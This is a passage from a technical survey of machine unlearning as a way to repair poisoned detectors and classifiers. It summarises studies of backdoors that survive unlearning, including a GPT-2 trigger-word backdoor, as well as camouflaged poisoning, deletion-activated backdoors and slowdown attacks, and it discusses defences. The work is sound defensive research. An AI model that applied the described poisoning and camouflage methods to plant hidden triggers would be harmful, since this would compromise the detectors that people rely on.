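instead of maximising the loss itself. This quantity stops changing once the loss reaches B, so the ascent ends there. An operator could set B slightly above the alarm threshold. With B at 1, the example would stop after 13 steps, with an error of about 1.07.

Catastrophic forgetting means that the detector loses what it had learned about normal behaviour while it learns the correction. Training on old normal samples at the same time can prevent this if the operator still has them. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, researchers who study detectors that keep learning usually assume that old data is no longer available.

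Du and colleagues tested their approach with two types of neural detector on three real-world tasks and reported significantly fewer false positives and false negatives. According to the survey, the approach works with most detectors of this kind, including autoencoders and LSTMs. However, the corrections came from mistakes that analysts had labelled, so these results do not show whether the method can undo a poisoning attack.

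### Removing a backdoor from a traffic classifier

One test with planted poison used a website fingerprinting classifier, which identifies the sites that people visit through Tor. Tor hides its users' activity by relaying encrypted traffic through several computers, but the number and direction of the packets can still reveal the site. Although the classifier doesn't detect attacks, it can be poisoned just as a detector can, because whoever controls a website's server can add a trigger to the traffic it learns from.

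Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack*, planted 3,000 poisoned recordings in each of two datasets, one with about 250,000 recordings from 100 websites and the other with about 400,000 from 200. Without a list of the poisoned recordings, their method started from 300 test recordings known to contain the trigger and used influence scores to find the training recordings responsible.

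The method then selected parameters that mattered much more for the suspected poison than for the remaining data, and reduced them without retraining. It measured importance with Fisher information, which indicates how sensitive the model's output is to each parameter. Selective Synaptic Dampening works similarly.

The table compares the result with three standard classifiers trained on the poisoned data without any defence. Each figure is the share of recordings that the classifier matched to the correct website.

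| Classifier | 100 sites: poisoned recordings | 100 sites: clean recordings | 100 sites: test set | 200 sites: poisoned recordings | 200 sites: clean recordings | 200 sites: test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 3.8% | 99.3% | 12.4% | 0.9% | 98.9% | 4.1% |
| TF | 1.9% | 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.0% | 0.8% |
| AWF | 8.0% | 96.6% | 44.7% | 4.8% | 96.1% | 39.2% |
| With unlearning | 87.0% | 96.3% | 83.2% | 83.8% | 94.8% | 79.5% |

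The backdoor had much less effect on the classifier with unlearning. But Yuan and colleagues give no accuracy for their classifier before poisoning or for one retrained without the poison, so readers cannot tell how much of the damage they repaired. The comparison with three other classifiers does not show this either, because those classifiers may differ from the repaired one in other ways.

Choosing the right parameters was essential. In a further test with 2,500 poisoned recordings, Yuan and colleagues reduced almost all the parameters instead of only the selected ones. On the 200-site dataset, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 26.2% on poisoned recordings and from 95.0% to 69.5% on clean ones. Setting the selected parameters to zero did less harm, leaving accuracy at 67.1% on poisoned recordings and 91.7% on clean ones. The unlearning step took about 18 seconds on this dataset.

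### Poison that survives unlearning

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2025) reports the main negative result. None of the eight unlearning methods it tested removed the effects of every attack, even when given a complete list of the poisoned samples.

They used four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Model and data | Effect of the poison |
|---|---|---|
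| Indiscriminate | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | Lowers accuracy on all images |
| Targeted | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | Makes the model misclassify one chosen image |
| Backdoor | GPT-2, IMDb film reviews | Makes the model misjudge reviews that contain the word "Disney" |
| Gaussian | Both | Leaves a measurable trace in the model without affecting its accuracy |

The targeted attack makes small changes to correctly labelled images. The backdoor attack mislabels the 355 training reviews that mention Disney. The Gaussian attack adds random noise to some training samples, and the researchers keep a record of the noise. If the model's gradients still correlate with that noise after unlearning, then unlearning has not fully removed the samples' influence.

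Six of the eight methods were continued training, continued training with added noise, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening. The other two changed only the network's last three layers, one by continuing to train them and the other by retraining them from scratch. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, which meant 10 passes over the data for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues considered this generous, because a method that takes nearly as long as retraining has little purpose.

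The table gives test accuracy for the indiscriminate attack after 10 passes. Retraining without the poison produced an accuracy of 89.2%.

| Poisoned images | Before unlearning | Continued training | SCRUB | Last layers, continued | Last layers, retrained | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 (1.5%) | 81.7% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 71.2% | 49.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 77.2% | 87.6% | 85.5% | 72.7% | 50.7% | 10% |
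| 1,250 (2.5%) | 69.6% | 86.7% | 84.2% | 63.8% | 43.3% | 10% |

Continued training recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that SCRUB completely failed against this attack, but in their figures it recovered between half and three quarters of the loss. Gradient ascent destroyed the model, reducing its accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing with ten classes. Changing only the last layers gave worse results than doing nothing. The version with retrained layers was still gaining accuracy when its budget ran out, so some of its shortfall came from unfinished training.

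The design of the indiscriminate attack helps explain why continued training worked. The attacker first picks a bad set of parameters, then creates poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that point, so training settles there. Once the operator deletes the poison, the gradients of the clean data move the model away from those parameters. Pawelczyk and colleagues placed no limit on how much the attacker could alter the images, and they acknowledged that this might be unrealistic.

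Continued training kept the models accurate but usually failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks. Gradient ascent removed some of both kinds of poison from ResNet-18 but lowered its accuracy by well over 10 percentage points, and it brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. Continued training with added noise worked best against the Gaussian attack on images. In one test, it reduced the average trace from 0.346 to 0.234, which left about two thirds of the trace in place, whereas complete removal would give 0. On GPT-2, it lowered accuracy by roughly 10 points.

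The results for the targeted attack need some caution. The attack succeeded on only about 30% of the images the researchers chose as targets, so they could test unlearning only on that 30%.

None of these tasks involved a security detector. The GPT-2 experiment is the closest to one, because sorting reviews into positive and negative resembles sorting mail into spam and ham, and a trigger word could work the same way in both. Image classification is less similar to malware detection, because an attacker can alter an image far more freely than a program that must keep working. The failures show that an operator cannot assume approximate unlearning will work, but they do not predict the detection rate of a repaired malware classifier.

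### Two explanations for the failure

Pawelczyk and colleagues first suggest that removing poison requires a larger change to the model than removing ordinary samples. To test this, they trained a logistic regression classifier on features extracted by ResNet-18. Such a classifier has a single best solution, so they could measure exactly how far that solution moved after retraining. It moved much further when they removed poisoned samples than when they removed random clean ones. An unlearning method limited to a few steps may therefore not change the model enough to remove the poison.

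The paper's second explanation is that poison moves the model in a direction that clean data hardly affects. In a linear regression experiment, the direction from the poisoned model to the retrained one was almost perpendicular to the direction in which clean samples pushed the poisoned model. The spam filter with a separate weight for the trigger word is an extreme case.

If distance is the only problem, more computation will eventually solve it, but if the direction is wrong, longer training on clean data may achieve little. Most training programs also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which would slowly erase the trigger word's weight. But with the settings Pawelczyk and colleagues used for continued training on images, and assuming batches of 128, ten passes would reduce such a weight by only about 2%.

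Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that completely removing the effects of poisoning requires updates that use the poisoned samples themselves. Gradient ascent uses these samples, but it can do more harm than good.

### The limits of gradient ascent

Gradient ascent assumes that a model that has forgotten some samples should perform badly on them. This is often false. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, begin with a deletion set chosen at random. The retrained reference has never seen these samples, so it should do about as well on them as on any other new data:

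P(|test accuracy − accuracy on deletion set| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2 × |U| × ε²)

P is a probability and |U| is the number of deleted samples. For |U| = 1,000, the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. This agrees with an experiment by Li and colleagues, in which ResNet-18, retrained without 1,000 random images, correctly classified 90.1% of those images and 92.9% of the test images. Pushing accuracy on the deleted images far below 90% would therefore have moved the model away from the retrained reference model.

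Adding descent on the remaining data does not always help. Suppose every training sample is identical, with one feature of value 1 and the label +1. The model has a single weight w and minimises

e^(−w) + 0.05 × w²

The first term is the loss, and the second keeps the weight w small. The best value of w is about 1.75. Deleting some of the samples does not change the average loss, so retraining gives 1.75 again. But if descent on the remaining samples and ascent on the deleted ones are weighted equally, they cancel exactly, leaving only the second term, and w falls to 0. The model then no longer recognises the class, so the operator would have had a better detector without unlearning.

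Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for logistic regression, where the kept and deleted samples are similar but not identical. For a range of deletion set sizes, the combined method moves the model in the opposite direction from retraining. Stopping early doesn't help, because even the first step goes in the wrong direction.

Further training on the remaining data may not repair the damage either. In another of their examples, a small network classifies 14 samples at four positions on a line:

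| Position | Samples | Class |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | Negative |
| 1 | 4 | Positive |
| 3 | 1 | Negative |
| 4 | 4 | Positive |

The trained network misclassifies only the sample at 3. The operator then deletes two of the four samples at 4. Retraining keeps the same boundary and classifies 11 of the remaining 12 samples correctly. With combined ascent and descent, the two deleted samples cancel out the two that remain at 4, as if there were no data there. The boundary then moves so that the network classifies the sample at 3 correctly but misclassifies both samples at 4, leaving only 10 of the 12 correct. Further training cannot fix this because the solution is a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss.

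Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested gradient ascent, alone and alternating with descent, on a small image-recognition network. Most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it. Some successful runs took about 25% of the computation of full retraining to delete 0.2% of the data.

The deletion sets in these experiments were ordinary samples, but the argument also applies to poison. The effect of gradient ascent depends on how the retrained reference would classify the poisoned samples. If an attacker has labelled spam as ham, the reference will usually classify it as spam, so raising the loss on those samples moves the filter towards the reference, at least at first. In a clean-label attack on a malware classifier, the reference would still classify most of the poisoned programs as benign, because they are harmless. Gradient ascent would train the classifier to label them malicious,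 which could raise its false positive rate on similar programs.

### Better results on flipped labels and simple backdoors

Li and colleagues found that several approximate methods could repair ResNet-18 after two simpler attacks. The first attack swapped labels between pairs of classes for 2,500 or 5,000 images (5% or 10% of the training data). The second added a small square patch to 5,000 images and labelled them all as one class. As in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, each method received the complete deletion set.

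A successful repair from flipped labels had to restore test accuracy and also stop the model from reproducing the false labels. For the backdoor, it had to stop the patch from working while keeping the model accurate on clean images. The table summarises the results for seven of the methods:

| Method | 2,500 flipped labels | 5,000 flipped labels | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, Unrolling, SalUn | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
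| First-order, second-order | Accuracy restored, false labels remained | Repaired | Repaired |
| PGU | Accuracy restored, false labels remained | Accuracy not restored | Repaired |
| FCS | Repaired | Repaired | Patch still worked 35% of the time |

The first-order and second-order methods are probably those of Warnecke and colleagues. In a test that deleted 1,000 ordinary images, they took 0.008% and 1.2% of the time needed for retraining. But the second-order update barely changed the model, which still classified all of the deleted images correctly, while the retrained network got 90.1% right. A first-order update grows with the number of deleted samples if the constant τ stays the same, which might explain why it worked on 5,000 flipped labels and not on 2,500.

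One method, L-CODEC, failed completely on the backdoor. After unlearning, the model assigned nearly every image to the attacker's chosen class, so its accuracy on clean images was 10%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The type of poison explains part of the difference. Flipped labels contradict the clean images of the same classes, so the remaining data pushes the model towards the right answer. In the targeted attack, the poisoned images already have the right labels and the model is wrong about only one chosen image, so there is much less for the remaining data to correct.

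But false labels alone do not make poison easy to remove. The "Disney" backdoor used them and still survived in GPT-2. When the researchers poisoned all 355 reviews that mentioned Disney, deleting those reviews left no examples from which the model could relearn the word during continued training. Li and colleagues' backdoor patch was also absent from the remaining images, but most of the methods that removed the backdoor used the poisoned samples as well as the clean ones.

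The choice of methods also matters. Only SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening appear in both studies, and neither worked reliably in every test. SCRUB repaired ResNet-18 after both attacks in Li and colleagues' study, but it could not remove targeted poison in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the patch backdoor but lowered test accuracy when Li and colleagues used it on flipped labels.

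The studies also defined success differently. Li and colleagues counted a backdoor repair as successful if the patch rarely worked and the model stayed accurate. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared each result with retraining and counted any remaining gap as a failure. By their standard, continued training failed against the indiscriminate attack, even though it recovered more than 80% of the lost accuracy in most cases. An operator with a badly damaged spam filter might accept such a repair until a retrained filter was ready.

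The Gaussian test is even stricter, because it detects traces that have no significant effect on accuracy. Such a trace matters if the operator has promised to erase someone's personal data, but it does not necessarily lower the detection rate. The targeted and backdoor attacks that survive unlearning are more serious for security, because the model still makes the mistakes the attacker wanted.

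## When the wrong samples are removed

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave every unlearning method a complete and correct list of the poisoned samples, but operators rarely have one. In some systems, an attacker can influence which samples operators delete.

### Why leftover poison can defeat retraining

If the deletion set misses some poisoned samples, the reference model retrained on the remaining data also learns from them. Exact unlearning reproduces that reference model, so its completeness is 100% even though the model is still poisoned.

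The harm depends on what the leftover samples teach. Take two attacks on the example spam filter, each with 101 emails. In one, the filter learns the emails as spam, and they contain the word that otherwise occurs in 100 ham and 5 spam emails. In the other, it learns them as ham, and they contain a made-up trigger word that occurs in no clean email. The table shows how the words' scores change as the operator removes the poison:

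| Attack emails removed | Ordinary word: raw score | Trigger word: smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| 51 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| 81 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| 91 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| 101 | 0.048 | 0.5 |

The ordinary word's spam score recovers gradually as the operator removes the poison. The trigger word is still a strong sign of ham after 90% of the poison is gone, because ten attack emails labeled as ham still contain it and no clean spam does.

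Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They use "corrective unlearning" to mean repairing a model when only some of the bad data is known. They poisoned 1% of the training images by turning a few pixels in one corner white and giving all these images the same label. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, chosen at random, and measured how well the repaired model classified new images with the same white pixels.

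Retraining brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poison was known, and even 80% was not enough to remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, removing 80% of the 500 poisoned images left 100, or 0.2% of the training data. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data from the start, so 100 images were evidently enough to plant the backdoor.

The 80% figure is therefore specific to this attack. If k poisoned samples are enough to plant a backdoor and the attacker has planted m, the operator has to find more than

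1 − k/m

of them. With k at 100, that is 80% of 500 samples but 95% of 2,000. An attacker can make an incomplete search less useful by planting more poison than the backdoor needs. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still gives 80% as the level below which existing methods degrade rapidly.

Continued training and SCRUB also performed poorly against the backdoor, because they too learn from the remaining data. Retraining did better in a second test, where Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cat and dog images. The more of the mislabelled images they identified, the more accurate the retrained model was.

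### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), developed by Foster and colleagues, doesn't train on the remaining data at all. It looks for the parameters that store the poison's influence and shrinks them:

1. For every parameter, SSD measures how sensitive the loss on the known poisoned samples is to that parameter. It uses the average squared gradient, which approximates the Fisher information. This is the parameter's importance to the deletion set.
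2. It calculates each parameter's importance to the whole training set in the same way.
3. It divides the first value by the second and selects the parameters whose ratio exceeds a threshold α.
4. It shrinks every selected parameter:

new θ = θ × min(λ × importance to training set / importance to deletion set, 1)

The constant λ controls how strongly SSD shrinks the parameters. With λ at 1, a parameter with a ratio of 100 shrinks to a hundredth of its value. A lower α makes SSD change more of the model.

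The undiscovered poison is part of the training set in step 2, so it could protect the parameters that store the backdoor, but it has little weight in the average. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and the clean samples do not use a parameter, that parameter's ratio is still about 100.

In tests by Goel and colleagues, SSD removed the backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. But average accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

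SSD did nothing to correct the confusion caused by swapping cat and dog labels. A few parameters had far higher ratios than all the others with the backdoor, but not with the swapped labels, which suggests that the confusion was spread over many parameters that the model also needed for other images.

### Potion

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) reduced the damage that SSD does to the rest of the model. They suspected that poor estimates of importance caused much of it. If SSD wrongly estimates a parameter's importance to the training set as near zero, the ratio becomes huge and SSD shrinks a parameter that the model needs. Potion measures importance from the size of the model's output instead of its loss, using a formula that produces fewer extreme values.

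Potion also changes how the operator chooses α. Goel and colleagues had tried 50 combinations of α and λ and chosen the one that best balanced validation accuracy against the share of known poisoned images whose classification changed. This criterion favors settings that change the classification of every poisoned image. With ten classes, however, about a tenth of those images already belonged to the attacker's chosen class and had the right label, and the method can change their classification only by damaging the model.

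Potion starts with a high threshold and lowers it in small steps. After each step, it checks how often the model still gives the known poisoned images the attacker's label. It stops when this rate falls below 20% of its original value. The cutoff is above zero because the attacker's label may be correct for some of these images.

The table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first two columns of results cover poison fractions of 0.2%, 1% and 2%, with 10% to 100% of the poison known. In the last two, the operator knew of only one poisoned image. "Poison healed" compares accuracy on images with the trigger to the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison.

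| Method | Poison healed | Change in accuracy on other images | One known image: poison healed | One known image: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining | 40.7% | +0.04 points | 19.5% | +0.11 points |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.68 points | 18.2% | 0 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.41 points | 68.0% | −1.34 points |

The average for retraining includes the cases where the operator knew of all the poisoned images and retraining worked. When the operator knew of only one, retraining and SSD removed almost none of the backdoor. Potion removed much of it, though its results varied widely.

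Potion took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. A single run of SSD took 4.4 seconds, but trying all 50 combinations at that speed would take longer than retraining.

### Shared patterns and scattered errors

Potion works only if the bad samples have something in common. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested it on random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a backdoor trigger. Potion repaired the backdoor but failed badly on the random labels, which have no shared pattern for the model to store in a few parameters.

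Undiscovered samples also do less harm when their errors are scattered. If a random image has the wrong label, a retrained model may learn that mistake, but it doesn't spread to other images. By contrast, a few images with a trigger teach the model a rule that it applies to every image containing the trigger.

Their own method, REM, is meant to work in both cases. It accepts that training on the remaining data will bring back some of the poison's influence, and tries to confine that influence to a part of the network that it can discard:

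1. REM adds new, untrained neurons to the poisoned network.
2. It makes the original part forget the known bad samples, using a milder form of gradient ascent. This also damages the model.
3. It repairs the damage by training on all the data, including the bad samples. The known bad samples all pass through the same small set of new neurons, which learn the bad pattern. Other samples pass through random sets. REM keeps pushing the original part to forget the known bad samples at the same time.
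4. It discards the new neurons.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad images, averaged over the three kinds of bad data and ten levels of knowledge from 10% to 100%:

| Method | Bad images classified correctly | Clean test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
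| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Gradient ascent did surprisingly well on average but failed in some conditions. An operator who doesn't know what kind of poison is in the data would take a considerable risk by using either Potion or gradient ascent.

### What carries over to detectors

These results all come from image classifiers, but scattered errors and shared patterns also affect detectors differently. Randomly mislabelled posts hardly affected Cao and Yang's Facebook spam filter, but a coordinated group of posts made it miss most spam. Leftover poison is therefore likely to matter most after a coordinated attack or a backdoor.

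Existing search methods can find more than 80% of the poison under good conditions. KARMA usually found nearly all the poisoned emails, but it found only slightly more than 80% in one round when the administrator had few of the filter's errors to work with. For malware classifiers, Severi and colleagues found that removing only part of the poison had unpredictable results.

Repair can be easier when there are only two classes. Goel and colleagues repeated their backdoor test on PCam, a set of medical images that show either cancer or no cancer. SCRUB worked much better there, even with an incomplete list, because a model moved away from the wrong label can only output the other one. The same should apply to spam that an attacker has labelled as ham.

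Clean-label poison removes this advantage, because the poisoned files are harmless and a repaired malware classifier should still label them benign. Potion would keep shrinking parameters until the classifier labelled most of these files malicious, and REM has a similar stopping rule. Both methods would need a different rule for clean-label attacks. An operator who had malware samples containing the trigger could stop when the classifier began to detect those samples.

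The image experiments also assumed that the known samples were a random selection of the poison, as they would be if an operator inspected a random part of the training data. A filter that looks for outliers instead finds the most conspicuous samples, and may miss every sample that carries a second trigger. SSD and Potion cannot be expected to remove a backdoor if the deletion set contains no example of it.

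An operator can also use the known poisoned files to search for the rest. If those files reveal the trigger, the operator can look for it throughout the archive. Goel and colleagues expect this to work when the manipulation is easy to recognise, the samples have few features and many of the poisoned ones are known. They cite theoretical results suggesting it may be impossible when the manipulation is subtle, the samples have many features and few of the poisoned ones are known.

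### Clean samples in the deletion set

KARMA discarded a median of about 9% of the clean emails along with the poison. Goel and colleagues mention such mistakes as a further complication but did not test them.

KARMA builds its suspect groups from similar samples, and outlier filters pick unusual ones, so either could discard most of a rare malware family or all the legitimate mail in a language that few users write. Random mistakes would do little harm, since a malware family with 48 training samples would lose four or five.

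Unusual samples are also the hardest for a detector to replace. By Feldman's definition, which Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues use, a model has memorised a sample if it is much more likely to classify that sample correctly when trained with it than without it. Models memorise mainly unusual samples. Deleting one of a thousand similar spam emails changes little, because the filter can learn the same pattern from the others.

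Suppose a technical term occurs in 20 ham emails and one spam email in SpamBayes's training data. Its smoothed score is 0.07, a strong sign of ham. If the operator wrongly deletes the 20 ham emails, the score rises to 0.75, because the only remaining evidence is the spam email. This has the same effect on the word as a dictionary attack. Few messages contain the term, so the filter's overall accuracy would barely change.

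With retraining, the detector loses only what it learned from the deleted clean samples. Gradient ascent does more harm because it trains the detector to get those samples wrong. Clean samples in the deletion set also weaken SSD. If nine in ten samples in the set are clean, as KARMA's rates would imply at a poison fraction of 1%, SSD's ratio for a parameter that only the poison uses falls from about 100 to about 10, so that parameter stands out much less from the ones the detector needs.

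Retraining and SSD therefore need different lists. Retraining needs a list with nearly all the poison but can tolerate some clean samples, while SSD can work with a small part of the poison if the list contains few mistakes. An operator with a long, unreliable list could check a random part of it by hand and give SSD only the confirmed poison. Before retraining on what is left, the operator could also count the flagged samples by malware family, language and sender, and look more closely at any group that would be removed completely.

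### Camouflaged poison

An attacker who can choose which samples are deleted can activate poison that was harmless before. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) call this camouflaged poisoning in *Hidden Poison*. The attacker adds poison to the training data along with camouflage samples that cancel its effect, so the trained model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the camouflage, and the poison takes effect.

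The same thing can happen with word counts. Suppose a made-up word occurs in 50 emails labelled ham and 50 labelled spam, and nowhere else. With equal numbers of ham and spam in the training set, its score is 0.5 and SpamBayes ignores it. After the operator deletes the 50 spam emails, the smoothed score drops to 0.01 and SpamBayes treats the word as strong evidence of ham.

Better unlearning does not prevent this attack. Di and colleagues tested it mainly with full retraining, because that is the ideal that other unlearning methods try to match, but it also worked against an approximate method. Their attacker aimed to make an image classifier misclassify one chosen image, and altered the poison and camouflage images so slightly that a person would still give them their original labels. The attacker needed considerable knowledge of the model, including its design, and had to be able to calculate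 its gradients.

Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *ReVeil*, showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor without access to the model. They camouflaged it with images that carried the trigger, random noise and the correct label. With five camouflage images for every poisoned one, the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 17.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 83%. They report that the backdoor also evaded three common detection methods, and that deleting the camouflage images restored a high success rate.

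This concealment requires a lot of data. The poisoned images equalled 1% of the clean training set, and the camouflage added another 5%. Limiting how much each user can contribute would make the attack harder, although an attacker might get around the limit by using several accounts.

### Activating a backdoor by deleting clean samples

Checking the deletion set for poison does not always help, because its samples may be clean. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) poisoned about 5% of the training data by adding a faint trigger to correctly labelled images from the attacker's chosen class and from other classes. Because the trigger appeared in several classes, the model associated it only weakly with the attacker's chosen class.

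They then used five approximate unlearning methods to remove clean images from the other classes. This weakened the competing associations, and the model began to assign images with the trigger to the chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate rose from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%, depending on the method, though another table in the paper gives the starting rate as 39.1%.

After unlearning, the models correctly classified at most 17.6% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.8% before. An operator would probably notice if a malware classifier similarly stopped recognising a whole category of files. Arazzi and colleagues did not test full retraining, so some of the effect may come from the approximate methods themselves.

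Of the three backdoor defences tested, only I-BAU helped much. It searches for small changes to the input that the model is overly sensitive to, and trains the model to ignore them. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate after unlearning from 92.7% to 59.4%.

*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) also examines attacks that use clean samples in deletion requests. It reports that none of the tested defences for detecting poisoned data could identify these samples, since they were not poisoned.

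### Making deletion slow

Deletions can also slow the operator down without changing the detector's verdicts. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) attacked certified removal, a type of approximate unlearning with a statistical guarantee that the result is almost indistinguishable from a retrained model. Their target was a version by Guo and colleagues for linear classifiers. It adds random noise during training to hide small errors, then uses an influence function to update the model after each deletion. It also tracks an upper bound on the accumulated error and retrains from scratch when that bound exceeds what the noise can hide.

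Each deletion uses up part of the limit, roughly in proportion to the square of the distance it moves the parameters, so a sample that moves them four times as far uses up about 16 times as much. The attacker makes small changes to training samples so that deleting them will move the parameters further.

Across four datasets, the attack reduced the number of deletions the system could handle between retrainings by 67% to 94%. In a test with two handwritten digits, the number fell from 132 to about 8. Accuracy before the deletions was 95.4% with or without the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

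Guo and colleagues found that retraining was about 1,000 times slower than a single update. At that ratio, the attack in the two-digit test makes the average deletion take about 13 times as long, but certified removal is still about nine times faster than retraining after every deletion. The attack forced the system to retrain after every deletion only in some settings.

Marchant and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot slow unlearning in naive Bayes, because the time it takes to subtract a sample does not depend on its contents. Other models can be made less sensitive to individual samples, but this tends to reduce their accuracy. An operator can also process deletion requests in batches, so that each batch causes at most one retraining. The data awaiting deletion then influences the detector for longer, which may be unacceptable if the batch contains poison or if the law requires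 prompt erasure.

### Who can cause a deletion

These attacks mostly assume a service whose users contribute personal data and can have it erased under privacy law. Some spam filters fit this description, because a user whose mail helped train the filter may ask the provider to delete that mail. Withdrawing a spam report can have a similar effect. But a spammer who only writes to spam traps has no account through which to request deletion, and someone who submits a program to a malware-sharing platform would probably find it harder to claim that the file is personal data.

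An attacker may not need to request a deletion, because many operators delete old training data on a schedule. If the camouflage is older than the poison, the operator deletes it first, and the next retraining activates the attack. An attacker could also try to make clean samples look like poison so that the operator removes them. Searches that rely on user reports, like KARMA's, are vulnerable to this if nobody verifies the reports.

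Operators can usefully check everything a contributor has supplied before deleting only part of it, because in camouflaged poisoning the samples left behind are the dangerous ones. Deleting all of that contributor's data removes both the poison and the camouflage, unless the attacker has split them between accounts. In SpamBayes, the operator can also see which words' scores a deletion would change most and check the remaining emails that contain them.

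Operators should also treat a detector as new after a deletion, because earlier tests cannot reveal poison that was inactive at the time. They can follow Bursztein's advice to run a new classifier alongside the old one, although a backdoor will make their outputs differ only if the traffic contains the trigger. The deleted samples may supply that trigger. ReVeil's camouflage images contain it, so if the new model suddenly assigns many of them to the same wrong class, the operator has a reason to stop the update and search the remaining data.

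## Checking recovery, and choosing between unlearning, retraining and rollback

A repaired detector can count as "restored" if it regains its old detection rate, regains its old false positive rate, gives the same answers as the retrained reference, or no longer responds to the attacker's trigger or target. A detector can pass one of these tests and fail another, so operators need to know which ones they have run.

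The table returns to the invented test of 200 malicious and 800 benign samples and compares four possible outcomes of a repair:

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Same answers as retrained reference | Detection of malware with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95% | 1% | – | 95% |
| Repaired, but flags too much | 95% | 5% | 96.8% | 95% |
| Repaired, but makes different mistakes | 95% | 1% | 96.4% | 95% |
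| Repaired, but lost clean samples | 90% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Repaired, but kept some poison | 95% | 1% | 100% | 5% |

The detector that makes different mistakes has the same error rates as the reference, since each misses 10 malicious samples and flags 8 benign ones. They err on different samples, however, so they disagree on 36 of the 1,000. In the last two rows, the deletion set was wrong, and exact unlearning reproduced a reference with the same fault. The leftover backdoor appears only in the last column because the ordinary test contains no malware with the trigger.

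An attack can look like an improvement to someone who watches only one rate. When Cao and Yang poisoned the Facebook spam filter, its false positive rate fell from 0.4% to 0.0%.

A test with the trigger also needs an unpoisoned filter as a baseline, because the right target is not always zero missed spam. Roychoudhury and Veldanda's filters, for example, let through some spam containing their trigger quotations even without poisoning. A repaired filter that let through the same proportion would have no backdoor left to remove.

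### How much a measured rate can show

The Facebook filter's detection rate was 99.1% before the attack and 98.5% after the repair. On about 21,800 test spam posts, this drop of 0.6 percentage points increased the number missed by two thirds, from about 196 to 327.

The gap could be due to chance, because the filter judges whole clusters of similar posts and a few misclassified clusters could account for all 130. If the filter judged each post independently, a gap this large would almost certainly not be due to chance.

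The repaired filter also classified 0.6% of test posts differently from the original. If that figure covers all of the roughly 121,000 spam and legitimate posts in the test, about 730 classifications changed. Most of these changes must have cancelled out in the two rates. Cao and Yang call the 99.4% agreement "completeness", but their own definition of completeness requires comparing the repaired filter with a retrained one.

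PJScan's figures are much less certain because the whole dataset contained only 65 malicious PDFs. Its detection rate of 81.5% matches 53 of 65. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a share measured on few samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of samples, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Poison in training set | Detection rate | Files detected, if 65 tested | 95% interval |
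|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 53 | 70% to 89% |
| 21.8% | 69.3% | 45 | 57% to 79% |
| 28.2% | 46.2% | 30 | 35% to 58% |

Cao and Yang say they tested on only half of the files, which does not fit these percentages. With 33 test files, the first interval would be about 66% to 91%.

The first two intervals overlap, but the smaller attack may still have done damage. If both detectors were tested on the same files, the strength of the evidence depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. Losing eight detections and gaining none would be strong evidence of damage, while losing 20 and gaining 12 would be weak evidence, even though the net loss is the same. An operator who tests a repair should therefore keep each file's verdict as well as the total.

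Most operators will have few samples that contain the attacker's trigger. If a repaired detector catches all k of them, its true miss rate on such samples could still be as high as about 3/k, at 95% confidence. That limit is 10% with 30 samples, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

### Resetting the threshold

Operators usually choose a detector's alarm threshold to keep false positives below a certain rate. Removing poison changes the scores, so a threshold chosen for the poisoned model may be wrong for the repaired one.

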